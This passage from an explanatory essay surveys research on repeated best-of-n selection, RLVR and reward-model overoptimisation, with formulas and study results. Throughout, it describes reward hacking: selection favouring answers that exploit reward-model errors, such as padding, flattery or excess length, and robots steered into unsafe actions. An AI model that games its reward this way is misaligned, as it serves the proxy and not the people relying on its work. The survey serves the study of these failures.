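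The pattern has small exceptions. One trained model solved a coding benchmark problem that the base model had missed. Models trained with three of the six algorithms also scored higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the 821 problems, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Even if RLVR only reweights outputs the base model can already produce, it can still improve a model's ordinary output a lot. After 450 steps of RLVR, the model solved only 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Closing that gap would more than double the trained model's single-attempt score, even if it solved no problems that the base model couldn't.

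Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. Papers disagree about the effect of reinforcement learning even in their titles. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites both *ProRL*, which claims in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", and *The reasoning boundary paradox*, which claims in its subtitle that reinforcement learning constrains language models.

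Some problems can also become solvable while the total number of solvable problems falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

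One proposed explanation is that much of the training is spent on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score. It can only make the model's most common solutions more common. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on those problems works only by making wrong attempts less likely. Repeated best-of-n has no equivalent step, and when every candidate is wrong, it still trains the model to produce the highest-scoring one.

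A method designed by Chen and colleagues, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, modestly expanded the set of problems a model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it raised the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems. On three other benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Some of the newly solved problems were probably solvable before, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Making such rare answers common would still be a substantial achievement for repeated selection.

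### Can models learn to combine skills?

Stronger evidence of new abilities comes from tasks that the base model can barely do. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of text and taught a model what each one does. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew.

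Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. The simplest form of repeated best-of-n uses next-token training to fine-tune the model on the winning outputs, so it may not produce the kind of generalisation that the optimistic case depends on.

In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic findings hold only where the base model already does well given many attempts. A benchmark on which it solves 96% of problems within 256 attempts leaves little room for new abilities. Yue and colleagues also measure the net change in total coverage after training, whereas Yuan and colleagues test whether the model can learn one particular new ability. A model can learn a skill on an invented task and still lose variety on ordinary mathematics.

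Training a model on separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach it to combine them. For *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

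Researchers still disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on three- to five-part chains of algebra problems if the model had already seen two-part chains. Without those examples, it did not improve at all, even though it had the individual skills. The paper acknowledges a tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports those results. It uses the same string functions as Yuan and colleagues and reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations.

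*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve larger puzzles than they had trained on, using arithmetic expressions with structures not seen in training, but some deeply nested structures remained difficult.

Some evidence also suggests that training changes the models internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. These features could support new abilities, or they could be a new way of doing what the base model already did.

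### Combining strengths from different prompts

Selective breeding can move a population far beyond its original range by combining genes from different individuals. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began repeatedly breeding maize from the ears with the most oil in their kernels. Average oil content rose from about 5% to around 20% after 100 generations, far above that of any original ear. Many genes affect oil content, and no original plant had the high-oil version of all of them. Sexual reproduction shuffled the selected plants' genes into new combinations, a process called recombination, and selection kept the best, until plants that would almost never have appeared in the first population became typical.

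Similarly, training on many essays with some of the 20 good decisions makes an essay with all 20 likely. But language models have no equivalent of crossing two parents. Fine-tuning might separate and recombine the strengths of different winners, or the model might just learn their common style. The Illinois researchers could also measure oil directly, while a reward model only estimates an essay's quality.

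Combining strengths may also help less than the sum of their separate benefits, since a joke that works in one essay can ruin another. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter by Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, explains that interactions between genes can similarly lead breeders to overestimate the gain from selection.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested combination directly in small transformers with 14.2 million parameters. They split a hard problem into easier ones, had the model solve those, joined the answers with a fixed rule, and trained the model to solve the whole problem directly. Over 12 rounds, one model went from finding its way through a single room to solving mazes of up to 13 rooms. Over eight rounds, another went from adding numbers of three to seven digits to adding numbers of up to 23 digits. Models trained on their own direct answers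 to the harder problems improved little or not at all on these two tasks.

Errors in the basic skill greatly reduced final accuracy. A maze model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.

Shin and colleagues also found a limit to generalisation. In the addition task, they removed every example where a digit had to carry across the join between two blocks. The model still learned to add such numbers, perhaps because it had seen carrying inside the blocks. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule for joining two parts took the longer of their two runs, so no training answer included a run that crossed the join and was longer than both. Accuracy on such runs fell almost to zero once they were three symbols longer than the longest run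 in either part.

Combining parts of different examples can therefore restore spread, because it produces answers better than any single example. It works when the training data contain those parts and the model learns how to join them. Shin and colleagues supplied the joining rule in their experiments, but nobody has an equivalent rule for combining the strengths of two essays.

### More computation from the same model

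Raising the sampling temperature mostly draws more widely from the model's existing distribution. It makes unlikely words more likely, whether they are good or bad choices. For example, a 100-to-1 preference between two words becomes 10-to-1 when the temperature rises from 1 to 2. Yue and colleagues found that their base model performed worse at temperatures above 1, as its text became less coherent. They also raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This improved its pass@k scores slightly, but they stayed below the base model's.

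Distilling best-of-n also gets better outputs from the same model. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, the writer Gwern describes it as training a model to be as smart as an ensemble of n copies of itself and robust to its own random errors. If one copy in ten happens to avoid a mistake, selection picks that copy's answer, and training on it teaches the model to avoid the mistake regularly.

The essay distinguishes added information from added computation. Choosing one of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits of information, and choosing one of ten adds at most 3.3. Most of the benefit comes from storing the result of a long search so that the model does not have to repeat it. This answers the objection that a model cannot learn from its own writing. But drawing more copies won't help if they all have the same blind spot. The essay contrasts this with chess, where searching further through possible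 moves can correct even systematic mistakes. The ensemble argument therefore explains how selection makes the most of the range of outputs the starting model already produces, but it doesn't show that selection extends that range.

Longer reasoning lets a model correct mistakes within a single attempt. In one of the base model's solutions that Yue and colleagues print, the first answer was a negative number of residents. A short reply would have ended there, but the model wrote that this was impossible, tried again, reached another contradiction, and got the correct answer of 73 on its third approach.

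Longer reasoning can restore variety to a model's outputs if different lines of reasoning lead to different good ideas, but it reduces variety if they all lead to the same answer. Wu and colleagues found this reduction in some models after RLVR. The models' word choices became less predictable on average, while their final answers became more alike.

### Feeding good answers back into the context

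A model can also revise its earlier picks or use them as examples for its next attempt. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this approach needs fewer draws than standard best-of-n. They treat a language model as a mixture of the kinds of writer in its training text, where the text already in the context determines how much weight each kind gets in what comes next.

Suppose a model imitates 100 writers equally often, and only one of them ever explains tides superbly, about one time in 100. Best-of-n then needs about 10,000 draws to find a superb explanation. If the context already contains answers typical of that writer, the model will continue as that writer would, and about 100 draws will be enough.

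Yu and colleagues' algorithm draws an answer, adds it to the context if its score passes a threshold, and repeats. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring answer. On hard prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of draws needed is

B + √(C × (A − B)).

A is the number of samples best-of-n needs, B is the number needed when sampling only from the best writer, and C is roughly the number needed to collect enough good examples. If A is 10,000, B is 100 and C is 400, the method needs about 2,100 in total. On easy prompts, where A is no larger than C, it saves no samples. The proof assumes that every answer above the threshold is more likely to come from the best writer than from any other. Yu and colleagues warn that if this is false, feeding answers back can amplify the reward model's mistakes.

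In the same theory, the model's output distribution is always a weighted average of its writers' distributions, so no context can make an answer more likely than it is for the writer most likely to give it. The method samples from a better part of the original distribution but adds no outputs outside it. Real models might combine the strengths of several writers, but the theory does not cover that.

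Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small Qwen3 models and five mathematics and science benchmarks, keeping up to three earlier answers in the context. It consistently outperformed best-of-n for the same number of draws. But on three of the benchmarks, the other methods caught up as the number of draws increased, which suggests all the methods were approaching the limit of the underlying model.

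Yu and colleagues' results depended on which answers they fed back to the model. When they fed back every recent answer, good or bad, the model did slightly worse than best-of-n on easier problems from one benchmark but much better on the hardest ones. Feeding back the three highest-scoring answers worked less well than feeding back those above a fixed score, especially with few draws. On a hard problem, the three best answers may all be wrong, and the model then builds on their mistakes. Repeated best-of-n has the same risk because it keeps a winner for every prompt, however poor the candidates are. Requiring a minimum score would avoid some bad training examples, but it would also leave the hardest prompts with few examples or none.

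### New prompts, outside information and larger models

New prompts give the loop fresh sets of answers to choose from. They do not directly restore variety in answers to old prompts, but skills learned on the new prompts may carry over. *Composition-RL* (2026) made new problems by joining old ones, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The method still needs a way to check answers, which is harder for essays.

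Information from outside the model can restore spread in the model's outputs most directly, because it can supply ideas the model would almost never produce. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Human corrections, experimental results and newly published work could also supply missing ideas. But no stronger teacher exists for work beyond the best human and AI outputs.

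A larger base model may give far more probability to excellent answers, which would reduce the 1/q samples needed to find one. Its outputs may have a higher average quality, a wider spread or both. Size does not guarantee better coverage, though. Before training on joined problems, the 30-billion-parameter model in *Composition-RL* scored 58% on three-part problems, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 70%. Anyone who changes the base model between rounds should also test the new one without selection, since the improvement may come entirely from the larger model.

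## What do reward-model errors do to the gains?

The worked examples so far assumed a perfect reward model. With a real one, an answer can win by being good or by being overrated, and drawing more candidates turns up more of both. To work out how much of the gain survives, write an answer's proxy score as

score = true quality + error.

Suppose that quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations s and e, and that the size of the error has nothing to do with the quality. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the top-scoring candidate has an average score of E(n) × √(s² + e²), where E(n) is the expected best of n draws (1.54 for ten). On average, a share s²/(s² + e²) of any score is true quality and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives

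average quality of the winner = E(n) × s²/√(s² + e²) = E(n) × accuracy × s.

The last step holds because accuracy, the correlation between score and quality, equals s/√(s² + e²). The result is the breeder's equation again, now derived for best-of-n.

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, accuracy (the correlation between score and quality) is 0.71. The winner of ten draws scores 2.18 on average, but its average quality is only 1.09, so half of the apparent gain is error. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals the square of the accuracy, so at an accuracy of 0.5 it is a quarter.

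Developers more often measure how frequently a reward model picks the better of two answers. Under the same assumptions, that frequency is 1/2 + arcsin(accuracy)/π, which is 75% for an accuracy of 0.71 and 67% for 0.5. So a reward model that picks the better answer two times in three gives half the gain of a perfect one.

Reward-model errors reduce the gain more as the candidates become more alike. Suppose training halves the spread in their quality, from 1 to 0.5, while the error's standard deviation stays at 1. Accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and the gain from best-of-10 falls from 1.09 to 0.34. With a perfect reward model, halving the spread would only halve the gain.

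Exact copying also lowers the reward model's accuracy, even if the reward model never changes. Selection removes much of the variation in scores but leaves most of the variation in quality that the scores don't reflect. In the example with equal spread and error, one round of best-of-10 lowers accuracy on the new model's answers from 0.71 to 0.51.

The best answer from 1,000 people is 3.24 standard deviations above the model's starting average. If the reward model's accuracy is 0.5 instead of 1, the effect is the same as halving the spread in the earlier example. If every round restores the spread and the accuracy, each round adds 0.77 standard deviations, and the model's average passes the best human answer in the fifth round. With exact copying, this takes eleven rounds. A perfect reward model would need three rounds if the spread is restored and four with exact copying.

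By the fifth round with restored spread, the average score has risen by 15.4 but the average quality by only 3.85. The remaining 11.5 is accumulated error. In this simple model, that error is harmless, but in a real essay it may be padding or flattery.

### Why more selection can lower quality

In the simple model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so drawing more candidates brings diminishing gains but never a loss. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed error and show that it holds approximately for error confined to a narrow range. Some errors do not slow the gains at all. Wahi points out, for example, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

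In experiments, however, true quality often rises and then falls as selection continues. Researchers call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The simple model must therefore be wrong in some way.

The reward model's errors may grow outside its training data. Suppose people rated answers of 100 to 500 words and generally preferred the longer ones. The reward model may learn that length is good and give its highest score to a 3,000-word answer, although nobody rated one like it. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and report that optimised models in their other experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

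Some features also help only in moderation. A reward model might add one point for every example in an essay, when k examples actually improve it by k × (1 − k/10) points. The real benefit peaks at five examples, and an essay with more than ten is worse than one with none. Selection that keeps favouring more examples would improve the essays up to five examples and then make them worse.

Quality can also decline when the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality but judges some levels less reliably than others. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average. An answer that scores 2 then has an average quality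 of about 0.9, but one that scores 4 has an average quality of only about 0.3, because nearly all such scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. About one answer in 55 scores 4 or more, so a hundred candidates usually include at least one.

### Heavy and light tails

Errors unrelated to quality can also make selection fail if very large ones are common enough. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns are an example, and a bell curve is light-tailed.

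Their first theorem is that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by any amount while staying as close to the base model as one likes in KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. One output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A model that produced such outputs 1% of the time would score at least 10 points higher on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If the model instead produced errors above a million, it would need them in only one output in 100,000 to gain the same 10 points, and the KL divergence would be 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its outputs would be the same as before, so its true quality would hardly change.

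With light tails, this is impossible, because a limited KL divergence allows only a limited rise in the average, and that limit shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

These two theorems describe which models could exist, not which one training would produce. The KL divergence of best-of-n also depends only on n, regardless of the tails. Two of the other theorems are closer to best-of-n, because they describe keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises.

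- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the survivors' average quality eventually returns to the base model's average.
- If the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential curve, and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without limit.

Both theorems assume that error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error. An extreme score comes from a good answer with a fairly large error if the error follows a bell curve instead.

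Kwa and colleagues suggest limiting the reward to a fixed range, which helps when training balances reward against KL divergence. It would not help best-of-n, because squeezing the scores into a narrower range doesn't change their order, so the same output would still score highest.

Real reward models look mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores on the Llama texts were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. An outlier made the larger model's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

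They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence, about as much as best-of-1,700,000. That would raise the average score by less than 0.03, far less than ordinary selection does at the same divergence.

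The test measured scores rather than the errors themselves, although a light-tailed score makes heavy-tailed error unlikely. It also covered only two fairly small models, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. More importantly, light tails guarantee steady improvement only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. They suspect that the dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

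### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation with the gold and proxy reward models described earlier. As they selected harder on the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), at half of what it would be without the β term, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. They attribute the linear part mainly to noise that slows the gains without reversing them, and the β term mainly to errors the reward model makes outside its training data.

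Repeated rounds with the same reward model move along this curve quickly. If a reward model's curve peaks at best-of-1,000 and each round of best-of-10 copies the winners exactly, the formula gives the following gains.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent single round | Gain in true quality, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 10 | 74% |
| 2 | best of 100 | 95% |
| 3 | best of 1,000 | 100% |
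| 4 | best of 10,000 | 97% |
| 6 | best of a million | 78% |
| 8 | best of 100 million | 49% |
| 10 | best of 10 billion | 13% |
| 11 | best of 100 billion | −6% |

Someone who draws ten or a hundred answers from a fixed model would hardly notice the decline, because it takes many more draws to reach, but repeated rounds reach it easily. In the simple model with an accuracy of 0.5, eleven rounds would bring the model past the best of 1,000 people. Here they would leave it slightly worse than when it started. However, Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000 draws, which correspond to just under five rounds, so the last four rows extrapolate well beyond their results.

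With 90,000 training comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger reward models tolerated more selection. More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger models generally improved faster as data was added. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

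The reward model failed at about the same point even when the base model was better. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The curve for reinforcement learning has a different formula, d × (α − β × log d), and both its rise and its fall take much more KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Distilled best-of-n selects outputs as best-of-n does but also trains the model, as reinforcement learning does, so either curve might describe it better. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked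 like stopping early, and did not measurably improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence.

### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one. In their model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The share p therefore measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

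The formula takes the smaller of two limits. The limit with K comes from Mroueh's work and applies even to a perfect reward model. The limit with M comes from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for the prompt. If nothing is known about any other response, no method can do better than returning the best of those 2pM, and the expected best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large, and they prove the same limit for noisy preferences.

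Because the gain depends on the square root of a logarithm, the number of comparisons needed rises very quickly as the gain increases. The next table gives the fewest comparisons the formula allows for each gain, with p set to 0.01 for illustration.

| Gain, in standard deviations | Fewest comparisons | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | |
| 2 | 320 | 10 times |
| 3 | 4,450 | 14 times |
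| 4 | 149,000 | 33 times |
| 5 | 13 million | 90 times |
| 6 | 3.3 billion | 245 times |

A different p would change the number of comparisons but hardly affect the increases in the last column. Matching the best of 1,000 people would take at least 9,500 comparisons if the model's answers varied as much as people's, and at least 66 billion if they varied half as much. The variety of the base model's answers can therefore matter far more than the size of the preference dataset.

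The formula also suggests stopping at K ≈ log(pM), since selecting further risks overoptimisation and stopping earlier wastes data. Under exact copying, each further round of best-of-10 adds about log 10 to the KL divergence, so it needs ten times as many comparisons as the one before.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had their gold reward model label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts about code, mathematics, writing and other topics. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

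A curve in √(log M) fitted these peaks closely, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in M accounted for only 57% of the variation, and a curve in √M for 80%.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence for the square root. In that same setting, a curve in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% with the square root, and it did slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The choice matters for long extrapolations because every tenfold increase in data would add the same amount with log M, but less than the last with √(log M). Even with log M, steady progress would require exponentially more data.

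The good fit also does not confirm the reasoning behind the formula. In the theory, a comparison provides no information about other responses, but in the experiment the reward model had to judge new answers by generalising from what it had learned about others. A reward model that learned general principles of good writing could, in theory, exceed the limit. The experiment may also overstate the gains, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best n, which a developer would have to guess.

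Aouad and colleagues also checked whether the gold scores followed a bell curve. For the four prompts they examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The asymmetry was strongest for a creative-writing prompt about topics for motivational stories. If essays generally follow this pattern, exceptional ones are rarer than in the bell-curve examples.

### Rare errors and rare excellence

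A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail under heavy selection. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 answers perfectly but gives the other one, which is worthless, a score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The chance that a sample contains at least one such answer is about 0.1% for best-of-10 and 63% for best-of-10,000. Four rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to best-of-10,000 if the model learns to copy the selected answers exactly after each round.

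Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. They compare best-of-n with an ideal writer, using the measure of coverage that the section on rare outputs introduced. Call it C. A high C means that the base model seldom produces what the ideal writer would. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs and quality runs from 0 to 1, then best-of-n falls short of the ideal writer by at most roughly

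(C/n) × log(1/ε) + ε × √n,

leaving out constant factors. Drawing more candidates shrinks the first term, because good answers are more likely to turn up, but it increases the second, because overrated ones are too. The second term allows for the worst case, in which all the error sits in the rarest outputs, as in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so no cleverer analysis could remove the term. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3).

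Huang and colleagues show that for any method of choosing among the model's outputs, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼ × ε × √C. If excellent answers are as rare as worthless answers that also get full marks, no method can separate them by score alone, however much computation it uses. If one in a million outputs is excellent, C is a million, and guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 requires a reward-model error ε below 0.0004.

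These worst-case results count against the idea that repeated selection can surpass the best human outputs, because work that good is likely to be among the rarest things the base model writes. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be conservative. Real errors may be spread more evenly, in which case selection does better than the formula guarantees.

### Cautious and soft selection

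Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method that comes as close to the ideal writer as their lower bound allows, up to a constant factor. Instead of always returning the top-scoring answer, it makes an answer's probability proportional to its base-model probability multiplied by

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

Answers that score below λ get zero weight, and above λ the weight rises linearly with the score. The method chooses λ so that the weights average 1. A larger β makes the method more cautious, because no weight can exceed about 1/β when scores run from 0 to 1. With β at 0.05, an overrated answer that the model writes once in 10,000 times can become at most about 20 times as common, or one in 500. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this cap, so extra computation cannot push performance below the guaranteed level.

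The cap also applies to excellent answers, so one that the model writes once in a million times would appear only once in 50,000. The method prevents a collapse by limiting how much one round can change the model, but this also limits how quickly rare, excellent answers can become common. The best β also depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

In experiments, the cautious method helped most when the reward model was weak. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection. The cautious method avoided this loss, but its 0.9% gain was within the margin of error. With a stronger reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences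 across their tasks were not statistically significant, even though they tuned β for the cautious method and used a fixed n for best-of-n.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it limits every departure from the base model, including improvements. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error from each answer's score, then pick the answer with the highest adjusted score.

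The next table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 512 draws per problem. The researchers trained the penalty network only on the school mathematics problems.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

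On the school problems, selection by score alone peaked at 79.3% and then declined. The penalty recovered that loss and brought the result slightly above the peak. On the other tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. Yu, Wu and Block explain that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that only looked like good reasoning.

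Much of the penalty's benefit may come from rejecting unusual outputs. In one example, it moved a wrong solution with a missing final-answer line from first place among 1,000 to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. Favoring familiar answers makes sense when typical answers are often right, but work better than anything people have written would probably look unfamiliar too. A strong penalty could therefore stop the decline but also prevent selection from finding superhuman work.

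Soft selection is a simpler way to hedge against reward-model errors. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), so a single overrated answer does not automatically win. With a large β it resembles best-of-n, and with a β of zero it picks at random. If errors were normal and independent, soft selection would only reduce the gain, so its value depends on how unreliable the highest scores are.

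*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reward errors on simulated robots, where the researchers could control the errors exactly. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers then distorted the simulator used for scoring by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

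Across 60 tasks, the robot finished safely 43.8% of the time without selection. Choosing the best of 75 candidates raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulator and 47.0% with the distorted ones. On average, errors reduced the gain without reversing it, as in the simple model, but some tasks got worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda and the predicted positions were noisy, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75, although each figure comes from only ten attempts.

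With 75 candidates, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one point. These figures use the best β for each kind of error, and Khattar and colleagues found no β that was best in every case. The 53.0% and 52.2% results are higher than the 49.8% from ordinary selection with the accurate simulator. That may be due to chance, since each figure is uncertain by about three points, or to the fact that the simulator predicts only five steps ahead, so even its accurate score is a proxy for finishing the task.

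Khattar and colleagues also tried rejecting every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noisy positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. More candidates meant more chances that the simulator would wrongly predict a dangerous action to be safe and promising. No rule based on the same predictions can catch those errors, because nothing in the predictions distinguishes them. Catching them requires new information, such as a more accurate simulator or, for essays, fresh human judgements of the answers the reward model now scores highest.

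## Does retraining the reward model between rounds keep the gains coming?

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that one particular model wrote. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of the base model's answers, and each round then raises the average by 1.54 standard deviations, as in the restored-spread example. Only about 38 of those pairs would contain two answers better than the average after one round, and the expected number with two answers better than the average after two rounds is 0.01. From then on, the reward model has to rank answers at a level of quality where it has almost no training comparisons.

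Such a stale reward model may still be useful. If it has learned that clear explanations make essays better, that may remain true for essays much better than those in its training data. But if it has also learned to prefer longer essays, length may no longer indicate quality at that level, and Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimisation mainly to errors of this kind.

The remedy is to collect new preferences in every round:

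1. The current model writes pairs of answers to many prompts.
2. People say which answer in each pair they prefer.
3. Engineers train a new reward model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Selection and training go ahead as before, with the new reward model picking the winners, and the cycle returns to step 1.

Retraining the reward model can improve accuracy in the breeder's equation, but it does not increase spread. If the model's errors are unrelated to quality, even the gain from better accuracy is modest. In the earlier example, quality and error start with the same standard deviation. If training copies the winners exactly, four rounds of best-of-10 with a fixed reward model raise average quality by 2.7 standard deviations. Retraining between rounds raises this to about 3.0 if each new model's errors are as large as the old ones but unrelated to them. A perfect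 reward model gives 3.85. Retraining helps much more if it prevents the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Retraining between rounds can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With the illustrative values used earlier, Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 149,000 comparisons for a gain of four standard deviations, but only 32 for a gain of one. If the spread recovers after each round and people always compare the current model's answers, four gains of one standard deviation need only about 130 comparisons in total. These are theoretical minimums, and no real reward model would learn much from 32 comparisons. But the reason for the difference is general. Once a model routinely writes answers that used to be rare, people no longer need to search through thousands of ordinary ones to find two worth comparing.

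If the spread of scores narrows, labels become less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better of two answers 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point, but only 62% of the time when they differ by half a point. With the half-point difference, it takes nearly four times as many judgements to tell which answer is better with the same confidence.

### Four rounds with fresh preferences

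In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a loop of this kind under controlled conditions. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model using proxy reward models with 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers.

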